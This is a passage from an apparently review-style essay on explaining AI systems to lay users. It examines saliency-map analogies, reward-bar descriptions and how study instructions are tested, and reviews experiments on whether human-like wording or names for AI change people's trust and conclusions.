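In principle, automatic grouping can be extended further, since it needs only a set of situations and their rewards. In the grid, though, each group was a patch of squares that people could see at a glance. A group of ten thousand answers that happen to earn similar scores would need a name, and that name could be wrong. The exact version of the method also slows down as the number of situations grows, though faster approximations exist. Sanneman and colleagues call simplified explanations of language models' rewards a promising direction but haven't tested any.

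Examples of behavior can help explain a reward function without naming its features. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions With Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) pairs an agent's path with an alternative and shows the reward each would receive, so that viewers can work out what caused the difference. The explanations improved predictions of the reward for new paths, but a computer model made those predictions in place of a person. People may not learn the same things from such pairs, especially if the two paths differ in several ways.

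The finding that more detail takes more effort is the most likely to carry over, because it depends mainly on the reader. The ranking of the four forms is much less likely to carry over, because it comes from reward functions that could be written out as a list.

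## How analogies and instructions for lay users are written and tested

Lay users need some instruction before they can read a saliency map or a set of reward bars. In the tank game experiment, Anderson and colleagues told participants that saliency maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall" and that reward bars showed the score the AI predicted it would get. The first description is an analogy, and the second is close to a definition. Both are short and easy to follow, but someone who relied on them alone could misread either display.

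### The eyeball analogy

Comparing a saliency map to a gaze quickly conveys two features of the map. Each colour belongs to a particular object, just as eyes point at a particular place. Brighter colours mark objects with more influence on the agent's expected reward, much as people tend to look longer at things that matter to them.

The analogy between the colours and a gaze does not explain how the researchers made the maps. They changed one fact about an object, ran the agent again and measured how much the expected reward moved. Dark objects are those where the change made little difference. The agent receives the whole game map at every decision, but a viewer who thinks of the colours as a gaze might decide that it did not see the dark objects.

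The viewer might also mistake a bright object for a target. When a friendly fort is bright on the map for friends and enemies, it means the expected reward would change a lot if the fort belonged to the enemy. The agent may have no plans to attack it. The five maps for each attack are also confusing because a fort can be bright on the size map and dark on the health map, while a person looking at the fort sees its size and health together.

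Anderson and colleagues wanted people to learn more than location from the saliency maps. They wrote that the maps allowed participants to "infer intention" from the agent's "gaze". People usually look at something before they reach for it, so their gaze often does reveal their intention, but the agent doesn't follow this pattern.

The team also took the colour scale from gaze research, because Newn and colleagues had found it the easiest of ten ways to show how intensely a person was looking at something. That is a good reason to expect people to read white as "more" and black as "less", but it doesn't show that they will know what quantity the colours represent.

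### The score description

The description of the reward bars matches the definition of a Q-value fairly well. It leaves out that each set of bars belongs to one possible attack, but participants could see this on the screen. It also leaves out the discounting of future rewards, which they could not see. Because of the discounting, anyone who took the bars as a forecast of the final score could be badly wrong. If the agent is about to earn 100 points on each of its next 20 moves, its score will rise by 2,000, but with the game's discount factor of 0.9, the bars add up to only about 878.

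The description also omits where the prediction came from. The agent sometimes moved at random during training, so it still predicted friendly damage that it would no longer cause. Someone told only that the bars are a prediction will reasonably expect that damage to happen. A longer description could call the bars "the AI's estimate, learned in practice games where it sometimes moved at random".

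A designer can fix an incomplete definition by adding to it in this way. An analogy to eyes is harder to fix because people already know a lot about eyes, and the designer has to tell them which parts of that knowledge to ignore.

The two descriptions also make the displays harder to compare. People who saw only saliency maps were given an analogy, while people who saw only reward bars were given something close to a definition. If one group understood its display better, the wording could be part of the reason. Anderson and colleagues took care to make the displays "sound", meaning not simplified, but the eyeball analogy is a considerable simplification.

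### What an analogy carries over

Psychologist Dedre Gentner's 1983 structure-mapping theory explains why an analogy can teach people both true and false things. An analogy compares something unfamiliar, the target, with something familiar, the source. People match the relations within the source to those within the target, and the two do not need to look alike.

*Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from medicine. An AI system diagnoses prostate cancer from a certain pattern of glands, and the explanation compares this to recognising a unicorn by its horn. The pattern is a definite sign of the cancer, just as the horn is a definite sign of a unicorn, although glands and horns have nothing else in common. A patient can understand this relation without knowing what the glands look like.

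Drawing on Gentner and others, He and colleagues list three conditions for an analogy to work. Each element of the source should match exactly one element of the target, the source and target should share relations, and those relations should form a connected system. The connections let people infer things they weren't told. For example, once people have matched the agent to a person and a bright object to something the person is looking at, they can also apply what they know about looking, such as that people miss things outside their view.

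A different analogy would lead users to different inferences. For example, the tutorial could have compared the agent to a cook who remakes a soup, changing one ingredient each time, and records how much the taste differs. The ingredients correspond to facts about the objects, the taste to the expected reward, and the size of the difference to the brightness of the colour.

| What the viewer needs to know | Eyeball analogy | Soup analogy |
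|---|---|---|
| Each colour belongs to a place | Clear | Needs a separate explanation |
| Brighter means more influence | Clear | Clear |
| Someone changed the object and ran the agent again | Missing | Clear |
| The agent also received the dark objects | Suggests the opposite | Clear, since every ingredient is in the soup |
| The colour does not show whether the change was good or bad | Missing | Clear if the cook records only the size of the difference |
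| A bright object may not be a target | Suggests the opposite | Clear |

By this analysis the soup analogy is better, but it is several times as long, and a participant has to keep track of a cook, a soup and a notebook while learning a new game. Someone might also assume that the researchers removed every object, when they actually raised or lowered a fort's health by 30%. The table lists only the inferences each analogy allows, and real viewers may draw few of them or ignore the analogy altogether.

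### Do analogies help lay users?

Some evidence from medicine suggests that analogies help people understand numbers. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, describe several experiments on risk. Comparing risks to drawing a red ball from a jar did not help people tell a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 900, though it made both seem smaller. More familiar comparisons worked better. People solved medical problems more accurately after reading analogies such as how a car alarm protects against theft. In another experiment, people who were less comfortable with numbers could tell levels of risk apart only when these were expressed as cigarettes smoked per day.

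He and colleagues then tested analogies for an AI system's accuracy. For each of ten loan applications, 281 participants made a first decision on whether to approve it, saw the system's advice and made a final decision. One group saw only the advice, and another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third group read this figure with a comparison to either the AstraZeneca vaccine's protection against covid, the five-day weather forecast or the punctuality of French trains.

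The analogies had no significant effect on how much people relied on the system, even among those who were less comfortable with numbers. People's opinions of the topics used in the analogies, such as vaccines or French trains, could have interfered, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which each of 248 people saw analogies from different domains, and the result was the same. Successful analogies had a limited effect on how much people said they trusted the system, but this did not carry over to their decisions.

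He and colleagues suggest that participants understood the "75% accurate" figure well enough but overestimated their own ability to judge loans. This is plausible, since the 20 people who judged loans without advice in a pilot study were right only 43% of the time. But the main study measured reliance, trust and how helpful people found the analogies, and didn't test what they took the figure to mean. It is therefore unclear whether the analogies improved comprehension without changing decisions or had neither effect.

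The researchers expected the vaccine analogy to be the most familiar, but it is the weakest match in Gentner's terms because its percentage, though similar to the system's accuracy, describes a different relation. A train service that is 75% punctual gets three out of four trains in on time, just as the system gets three out of four decisions right. A vaccine's efficacy is the share of illnesses it prevents among people who would otherwise have fallen ill.

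The 2024 study tested analogies more like the unicorn example. In it, 280 people without medical expertise tried to detect skin cancer with help from an imperfect AI system. Some saw the medical features behind the system's answer, some also saw a plain sentence relating these features to the diagnosis, and some saw an analogy as well. He and colleagues found that the analogies did not significantly improve people's understanding of the system or their ability to tell when to rely on it. When people could choose whether to open the analogy, it may even have made their reliance worse.

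The plain sentence on its own did better. People who saw only that sentence were less likely to reject correct advice, although they also accepted more wrong advice. This makes sense if the main obstacle was not knowing how a medical feature related to the diagnosis. The sentence supplied that relation directly, while the analogy repeated it in a different setting and gave people something else to think about. The analogies did not significantly increase workload or slow people down, so the extra reading is unlikely to explain the result.

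Neither experiment used a saliency map or reward bars, and an analogy might help more with an unfamiliar picture than with a percentage. Still, the skin cancer result is a good reason to test any analogy against a plain statement of the same fact.

### Choosing an analogy by expert judgement

For an earlier part of the 2024 study, He and colleagues asked 100 crowdworkers to write 600 analogies for simple image-labelling tasks, such as telling high-calorie food from low-calorie food. The workers wrote them by filling in templates. One analogy was that mayonnaise is a sign of high-calorie food in the way that a trunk is a sign of an elephant. Five people who knew at least the basics of machine learning and explainable AI then rated about half of the analogies.

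These experts barely agreed on whether the two halves of an analogy described similar relations or whether the analogy was helpful. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was only 0.17 for similarity and 0.14 for helpfulness, compared with 0.64 for whether a sentence was grammatical. One analogy compared lemons, which are seldom found in high-calorie food, to hair, which is irrelevant for recognising a human. Two experts rated its helpfulness 5, the top score, and two rated it 1.

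Experts also rated analogies as more helpful when they scored well on other qualities, such as similar relations. This is partly because the rating rules required experts to give the lowest helpfulness score to any analogy that was factually wrong. Since the experts agreed so little, a colleague's opinion of the eyeball analogy will mostly reflect personal taste. A designer needs to find out what lay users conclude from the analogy.

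### Pilots and practice rounds

Researchers usually test their instructions in a small pilot study. Before collecting their 600 analogies, He and colleagues ran a pilot with seven people. Participants ran out of ideas after a few tasks, and some reused the examples from one task as answers to another. The researchers therefore cut the number of tasks from 12 to 6, gave each person only one kind of task, and added a list of everyday topics for inspiration.

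The pilot for the loan experiment checked the procedure and the difficulty of the task, but it showed no advice from the system. None of its 20 participants read an analogy, so the pilot could not reveal problems with the analogies. Anderson and colleagues also used a pilot to fine-tune their experiment, but they do not report what they changed.

Misunderstandings of a single phrase are especially easy to miss, because participants rarely notice them. In *EUCA* (2021), a project on explanations for people without technical training, participants saw "similar examples", which resemble the case in question, and "typical examples", which represent a whole category. Most took both for similar examples, and only a few realised that with a typical example "you're getting the average". Participants also made up a decision process for the AI by comparing the examples, although these showed nothing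 about how it reached its decisions.

Clarity ratings might never have uncovered this mistake, since participants found similar examples intuitive. The researchers could see it because they had people's own words. A think-aloud session is a systematic way to collect such comments. The participant reads the instructions, looks at the display and says everything that comes to mind, while the researcher listens for misreadings. With the eyeball analogy, the researcher could tell from a remark such as "it hasn't noticed that tank" which part of the description to fix.

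Practice rounds let people apply the instructions before their answers count. The Oregon State tutorial included three practice decisions, and the loan experiment had two example cases. These were the approval and the rejection that a simple statistical model had judged correctly with the most confidence. Easy examples are a sensible way to teach an interface, but they may also have led people to overestimate their own skill, which is the problem He and colleagues suspected.

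### What recent instructions tell people

Some heatmap studies give instructions that never explain what a heatmap is. In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) tested whether their method linked whole objects to sensible parts. They showed 32 volunteers 20 groups of three images with heatmaps and asked whether each highlighted region was a valid part of a named object, such as a burrito. The instructions give the example of a car, whose valid parts include its tires, roof and mirrors, and exclude irrelevant background.

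These instructions are clear and suit the researchers' question, which did not require participants to know that a model was involved. Because the instructions do not mention a model, the answers show whether people recognise the highlighted parts, but not what people think they can learn about a model from a heatmap. Anyone who followed the instructions would also have to reject an accurate heatmap of the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow.

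Instructions can also favour one display over another. Before asking participants to choose the best heatmap, Prabhakaran and colleagues gave them a detailed tutorial and told them to avoid maps that were too broad to be informative. This rule put Grad-CAM's blurry patches at a disadvantage, which may help explain why few people chose them. Participants might have disliked these maps anyway, but the study cannot separate their own preference from the effect of the instruction.

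For reward displays, the introduction has to explain more concepts. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of an agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Before seeing any explanation, their 270 participants learned about the agent's surroundings, its safety rules, possible attacks on it, Q-values and other key terms "in layperson language". They then watched videos of the agent succeeding, failing under attack, and succeeding under attack with a safety mechanism. Afterward, they answered questions about what the agent would do, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. Each correct answer earned them 10 cents on top of a base payment of $1.50.

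| Explanation | Correct, agent without safety mechanism | Correct, agent with safety mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward and risk at selected moments | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Diagram of the agent's overall strategy | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Both combined | 60.4% | 77.4% |

People who saw only the numbers for reward and risk did worst. These numbers are Q-values, so people who misunderstood the introduction to Q-values would have struggled to use them. The diagram alone did not require that knowledge, so the gap may reflect the introduction as well as the displays. The videos may also have helped everyone with the last question, since they had already shown how an attack ended with and without the safety mechanism.

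### Excluding people who fail a quiz

Attention checks are the mildest way to screen participants. A typical check is an instruction to select a particular answer, which anyone who is reading will do. The loan experiment had five, and only two of its 316 recruits failed any of them. The researchers excluded another 33 people for finishing in under seven minutes. People who pass these checks have read the text but may still have misunderstood it.

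Quizzes on the instructions test understanding, but excluding everyone who fails can remove many competent people. Silva and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone who missed even one of five questions. A fairly good reader with a 90% chance of getting each question right has only a 59% chance of getting all five right.

Exclusion is a more serious problem when the researcher wants to know whether the instructions work. Suppose 100 people read description A of a saliency map and another 100 read description B. People who understand their description average 70% on the main task, and those who don't understand it average 40%.

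| Description | Pass the quiz | Average score of everyone | Average score of those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 64% | 70% |
| B | 50 | 55% | 70% |

Description A is clearly better, but the two look identical after exclusion because the quiz has removed the people who didn't understand description B. A study that reports only the 70% supports claims only about lay users who understood the instructions. Researchers can avoid this by reporting how many people failed the quiz under each description and including them in the main analysis. If some knowledge of the rules is essential, researchers can explain the missed questions and let people try again.

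### Leaving out the training

Some researchers deliberately give people little or no training. Schuff and colleagues, for instance, skipped the practice round in their study of highlighted words because it would have hidden some of the change in ratings they wanted to measure.

Studies of untrained viewers are closer to ordinary use, because most people who come across a heatmap in an app will not have had a tutorial. Training can also teach people the answers the researcher hopes to find. If people learn from a tutorial that bright words influence the model's output most, and are then asked how much influence a bright word has, high scores may show only that they remember the tutorial.

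Bad results are hard to interpret, because people may have failed to understand the display or never learned what they were supposed to do. The Oregon State experiment reduced this problem with a long tutorial, so its results apply to people who have had a fair amount of help. Someone who sees reward bars for the first time on a product's screen may do much worse.

### An experiment to measure the eyeball effect

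Anderson and colleagues used the same analogy for everyone who saw saliency maps, so its effect on their results is unknown. An experiment to measure it could keep the game and the maps the same for everyone and vary only the description. Each person would be randomly assigned to one of four versions:

- the eyeball analogy;
- the soup analogy;
- a plain statement that brighter objects would change the AI's expected score more if they were different;
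- a colour key that says only that brighter means a higher saliency score.

The test should include questions that people would answer differently depending on which description they read. One could show a bright friendly fort and ask whether the agent plans to attack it. Another could show a dark enemy fort and ask whether the agent received any information about it. "Cannot tell from the map" should be an option for every question and the correct answer for some. If structure-mapping theory is right about this case, people given the eyeball analogy should find the important objects easily but do worse than the others on these two questions. Participants could then predict the agent's moves, which would show whether any misreading affects what they expect it to do.

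The study would need more people than the original Oregon State experiment, which had 124 in four groups. For three groups, He and colleagues calculated that they needed 273 participants to have a 90% chance of detecting a moderate effect, using a strict threshold because they were testing four hypotheses. Measuring reading time and workload would show whether the longer soup analogy is worth the effort.

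A similar experiment could test the description of the reward bars. All participants would read the original wording, and half would also read that the agent made random moves while it was learning. They would then see a large negative bar for friendly damage beside an attack on an enemy, and say whether they expected the agent to harm its friends. Few people who saw reward bars in the original study described this flaw, so one extra sentence might make a visible difference.

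## Whether the choice of words changes what people conclude

Comparing a saliency map to the AI's eyeballs is anthropomorphic language, which describes a machine in words that normally apply to people. Researchers in this field often write that a network "pays attention" to part of an image, or that an agent "wants" a reward and "thinks" an attack will earn it. Critics worry that readers take these words literally and assume the system reasons like a person.

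*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) collects several versions of this criticism. Emily Tucker, who runs a centre on privacy and technology at Georgetown Law, announced plans in 2022 to stop using the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" because the public might assume the technology can do more than it can. Francis Hunger argues that human-like language feeds hype and covers up the harm AI does. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) adds the linguist Emily Bender's objection that calling a model's false statements "hallucinations" may suggest that the model perceives things.

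Grammar may also affect what people conclude. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that the verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents ChatGPT as someone speaking on purpose. They concede that grammar may only strengthen an impression people already have.

That concession matters because people see minds in things without any prompting. Viewers in an experiment by Heider and Simmel described moving triangles and circles as chasing, fighting and fleeing. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) found that when people expected a robot to explain itself in human-like terms, the explanations mostly cited what it perceived, wanted or thought, and rarely what it felt or chose. So people may use "attention", "wants" and "thinks" on their own, and a designer who avoids these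 words may change very little about what people conclude.

### Ten names for the same kind of system

In the first study of *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) had 397 people each rate one of ten terms that researchers use for decision-making systems, such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm" and "sophisticated statistical model". Participants got only the term, with no description of the system.

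The name affected how people rated all six properties. It accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed and 36% of the variation in tangibility (roughly, whether people pictured something with a shape). The figures were lower for competence (18%), controllability (14%), human-like qualities (14%) and complexity (11%).

The result for human-like qualities bears most directly on the critics' claim. Participants rated how much they agreed that the system had qualities such as intentions, beliefs or free will, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ratings averaged 2.39 when the system was called "artificial intelligence" and 1.65 when it was called a "computer". The name mattered, but even people who read "artificial intelligence" mostly disagreed that the system had such qualities.

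The name made no significant difference when people compared the system with a human on 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison led people to take every name to mean simply "not a human".

In the second study, 622 people read a story in which a system either assigned a worker a maintenance job in a factory or evaluated his calls at a customer service centre. The researchers used six of the names for the system, and one group read about a human manager instead. The table combines the trust ratings with the ratings of human-like qualities from the first study.

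| Name | Human-like qualities (1 to 5) | Trust, evaluating Chris (1 to 7) | Trust, assigning him a job (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.39 | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Computer program | 1.76 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Automated system | 1.82 | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 1.90 | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Algorithm | 1.97 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 1.93 | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Human manager | – | 4.61 | 5.38 |

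When the task was to evaluate Chris, people trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" 1.19 points more than "artificial intelligence". This difference is about one standard deviation, a large effect for a change of name. They also rated the "sophisticated statistical model" 1.05 points fairer, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. "Algorithm" scored higher than "artificial intelligence" on both measures, and "robot" scored higher on trust.

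Langer and colleagues describe these as overall effects, but the regression estimates they cite apply only to the evaluation task. When the system assigned jobs, "sophisticated statistical model" was the least trusted name. Ratings of procedural justice, based on seven questions about topics such as bias and the chance to appeal, did not differ significantly between the names. The task also mattered more than the name, since trust in "artificial intelligence" was 2.46 points higher for assigning jobs than for evaluating people.

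The name given to a machine can change how much people trust it. Of the six names, "artificial intelligence" suggested the most human-like qualities, and people trusted it least to evaluate a worker. This does not fit the worry that human-like words make people trust machines too much.

*The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) also found an effect of wording. People preferred "algorithm" to "chatbot" in two studies, with 115 and 568 participants. In the larger one, they also followed advice more closely if it supposedly came from an algorithm. The measure was the Weight of Advice, which is how far a person moves from their initial estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. For example, someone who estimates a share price at $100, sees advice of $120 and settles on $110 scores 0.5. The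 result held for predicting share prices and for judging romantic attraction.

A chatbot is arguably the more human-like of the two because it holds conversations. But people have used chatbots before, and they may have been thinking of bad customer service.

### The same description with and without human-like words

A new name can make people imagine a different machine, so to test the effect of human-like language, researchers need to keep the machine the same and change only the wording.

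Inie and colleagues tested the effect of wording with 16 fictional products, in pairs such as two drones or two legal advisers. Each product had two short descriptions, one in plain wording and one in human-like wording. The human-like wording presented the product in one of four ways: as a thinker that knows or believes, an agent that monitors or chooses, a biological thing with neurons, or a speaker that tells people things. Across two studies, 954 people saw one product of each pair in human-like wording and the other in plain wording, and chose the one they would trust more.

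When people imagined using the products themselves, they chose the human-like description 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51.0%. This is not significantly different from half (p = 0.14), and with so many choices, any overall effect is probably no more than a few percentage points. The result was almost identical when people chose which product would give its users better output.

In the first study, people preferred human-like wording for recommender systems and personal assistants, and plain wording for drones. The researchers then swapped the kinds of human-like wording between products. People still preferred human-like wording for assistants when agent words replaced thinker words, but they showed no such preference for the tutoring and shopping products that now had thinker words. This suggests that the type of product matters more than the kind of human-like word. However, only five of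 the 32 tests on individual pairs were significant, and one or two would be expected by chance.

Participants' comments help to explain the weak results. Many distrusted both products and picked the one that could do less damage, so they would have had little reason to care about the verbs. One person, for example, wrote that they would trust AI more to transport goods than to transport people.

Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, gave 478 people a text with guidelines for either "trustworthy AI", a label that suits a person, or "reliable AI", a label that suits a tool. Participants then judged three stories about driver-assistance AI and answered eight questions about accepting the technology.

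The label had no significant effect on whether people blamed the AI or held it accountable, on their confidence in using it or learning to use it, or on their overall acceptance. It did affect answers to two of the eight questions. People who had read about trustworthy AI agreed more that the technology would be easy to learn (p = 0.048) and that it cares "about our well-being" (p = 0.003). Only the well-being result would remain significant after correction for eight tests. For that question, the published interval implies that the odds of a higher rating were about 1.6 times as high.

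Caring about people is the kind of human quality that critics expect such words to suggest. But the text about trustworthy AI told participants that such a system "should care about ethical norms", and Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge that people may have been responding to this sentence rather than to the label.

### Several pages of matched text

Participants read the most in the experiment by Hou and colleagues, which ran from January to May 2026. The researchers edited published articles about language models or recommendation systems into two versions with the same content. For instance, nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do" in one version and "the mechanisms behind them" in the other. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. The analysis included 815 people who passed a reading test, and 718 of them had read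 one of these texts.

The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers used Bayes factors to compare how much opinions changed in the two versions. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under another, so unlike an ordinary significance test, it can be evidence that there is no effect.

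With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, weak evidence suggested that the wording affected the outcome about human teachers. Of the remaining outcomes, the evidence favoured no difference on seven and was inconclusive on five.

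A null result is only useful if the method could have detected a change, so the researchers gave the remaining 97 of the 815 people articles about catastrophic risks from AI instead. Their view of AI's effect on society became more negative, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. They also lost confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37.

The check is convincing for opinions about society, because people answered the same question before and after reading. It is weaker for safety testing, because the questions before and after were different and always came in the same order, so the questions themselves may have caused some of the shift. For the other 11 outcomes, even the alarming articles produced no clear change, so the experiment may not have been sensitive enough to detect an effect of wording on some of them. Articles about catastrophe also differ from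 neutral ones far more than "think" differs from "mechanisms", so the check shows that the method can detect large effects but provides little evidence that it can detect small ones.

Participants also described a conversation between a person and a chatbot in their own words. If reading human-like language leads people to use it, those who had just read it should have used more of it. For the texts about language models, there was strong evidence of no difference (a Bayes factor of 18). The evidence of no difference was weaker when both technologies were combined (a Bayes factor of 2.9).

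### Metaphors before and after use

In most of these experiments, participants read about a system without using it. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, found that using a system can reverse the effect of its description. They told people that a travel-booking chatbot was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional, and gave a control group no metaphor. The chatbot was actually a trained human worker who did not know which metaphor the participant had read, so the service was equally good for everyone.

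The main analysis included 140 people, who rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. The metaphors for low competence were a toddler and a teenager.

| Rating | Low-competence metaphor | High-competence metaphor |
|---|---|---|
| How usable it would be, before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| How usable it was, after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |

People expected more from a chatbot described as an executive or a professional, but were less satisfied with it. Khadpe and colleagues explain this by contrast: people are pleasantly surprised when a "toddler" is helpful and disappointed when a "professional" makes a small mistake. Willingness to keep using the chatbot differed by about 0.7 standard deviations. Metaphors that suggested warmth raised the warmth people expected, but after the conversation the ratings of warmth no longer differed significantly.

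If the researchers had stopped before the conversation, they would have concluded that a metaphor that suggests competence improves people's opinions of a system. But a modest description might not help a weak system as it helped this chatbot, which performed as well as a person.

### How the positive and null results can both hold

Most of the experiments with clear effects gave people very little information. In the first study by Langer and colleagues, people had only the system's name, so any difference in their answers had to come from it. People who read several pages about a system learn what it does, who uses it and where it goes wrong, so the choice of a few verbs adds little. Langer and colleagues likewise suggested that details such as a system's accuracy would weaken the effect of its name.

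The changes in wording were also of different kinds. Most lay users think of a "robot" and a "sophisticated statistical model" as different machines, and it is reasonable to trust one more than the other to assess a phone call. The matched texts described the same machine in two styles. Names can therefore have a strong effect even if human-like language has a weak one.

The outcomes measured also differ. A person who has just read two sentences about an unfamiliar system has no settled opinion of it, so its name can shift their trust. By 2026, most people had heard a great deal about whether AI will take jobs, so one article was unlikely to change their minds. They had also come across human-like descriptions of AI many times, and half an hour of reading a plain version could hardly undo any effect of those descriptions. Hou and colleagues leave open the possibility that human-like language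 has an effect through repeated exposure, which a single-session experiment cannot rule out.

These explanations fit the results, but nobody has tested them together. A direct test would vary the name, the verbs and the amount of other information in one experiment, with the same outcomes for everyone.

A bigger gap for anyone who designs explanations is that none of the experiments tested whether people understood a saliency map or a reward display. Nearly all the outcomes they measured are attitudes, such as trust, fairness and opinions about society. The exception is the Weight of Advice, which measures behaviour, but people can follow advice without understanding it.

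The results on attitudes are poor evidence about comprehension. The eyeball analogy could lead someone to misread the dark areas of a map without changing how much they trust AI. Someone may also trust a "statistical model" more than an "artificial intelligence" but read the heatmap the same way under either name.

### The wording of test questions

The wording of questions in a comprehension test can also influence the answers. Suppose a researcher asks, "Why do you think the AI would attack this object?" In everyday speech, people ask why someone did something to learn that person's reasons. A participant will probably answer that the AI wants points or is afraid of the tank, and the researcher may conclude that the display made the agent seem human.

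Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing whether wording changes what people conclude, in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*. They showed 54 people short animations of traffic and asked about a blue car's behaviour. One question asked why the car "took these actions over different actions to reach its goal". Another asked how it "was influenced in the scenario to take these actions". A third asked what changes to the scenario would make the car act differently.

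The researchers then had 382 other people rate the answers. Answers to "why" referred more to the car's goals, desires or intentions than answers to the other questions did (p < 0.001), and less to what other road users were doing (p < 0.001). References to the road layout and traffic laws did not differ significantly (p = 0.44). For the same scene, a typical answer to "why" was that the car acted to obey the law and keep pedestrians safe, while an answer to "how" was that two pedestrians were waiting to cross.

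This is good evidence that the wording of a question affects the kind of explanation people give. It doesn't show that the word "why" is responsible, because the same question also mentioned a goal. Each person also answered all the questions about each animation, so people may have varied their answers to avoid repeating themselves, which would exaggerate the effect.

Calling the car "self-driving" made little difference. Half of the participants read this description and half read only "car", but people were just as likely to refer to the mental states of a self-driving car as to those of a human driver. In this experiment, the question influenced talk of purposes more than the machine's name did.

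People also rated explanations higher in quality the more the explanations seemed to refer to the car's goals, and they rated answers to the "why" question above descriptions of what would have changed the car's behaviour. Celar and Byrne had earlier found that people were more satisfied with such descriptions than with mechanical explanations, but their system only judged whether a driver was over the alcohol limit. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people may be more inclined to look for purposes in a complex system such as a self-driving car. High ratings for purpose-based explanations may therefore show that they suit how people think about cars, whether or not people have understood this particular car.

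An answer about purposes can be correct. "It attacked the fort to get the most points" is a fair summary of a set of reward bars, but it goes beyond what a saliency map shows. A "why" question can therefore favour reward bars over saliency maps even if people understand both equally well, because it invites an answer about purpose and only the bars supply one.

Using words for feelings also doesn't prove that someone has misunderstood. In the tank game, the participant with the highest score wrote that the agent "began worried about damaging its allies", then accurately explained how its expected rewards had changed. Anderson and colleagues themselves called the agent's flaw "paranoia". *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) argues that choosing a questionnaire sentence that mentions a robot's beliefs is not the same as attributing beliefs to it,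 and that people can attribute beliefs without saying so.

*Why Did the Robot Cross the Road?* (2020) asked people why they had chosen one explanation of a robot's behaviour over another, but replies such as "It makes the most sense" revealed almost nothing. The researchers suspected that participants did not know their own reasons and had imagined themselves in the robot's place. Readers of highlighted words may similarly fall back on their own judgement.

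Anderson and colleagues asked a "why" question at each decision, but their final question was about "the steps in the agent's approach or method", which is closer to asking about process. Their rubric still included marks for naming the agent's aim, so someone who described the steps correctly but left out the aim could lose a quarter of the basic score, depending on how the grader read the answer.

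Researchers could measure this bias by showing everyone the same display and randomly varying the question. Some participants would explain why the AI wants to attack a fort, and others would say what in the game led to the attack. Everyone would then predict what the AI would do if the fort were smaller or belonged to a friend. If the two groups gave different explanations but made the same predictions, the question probably prompted the talk of wanting. If people who wrote that the AI was afraid also expected it to run away, that would suggest they meant what they wrote.
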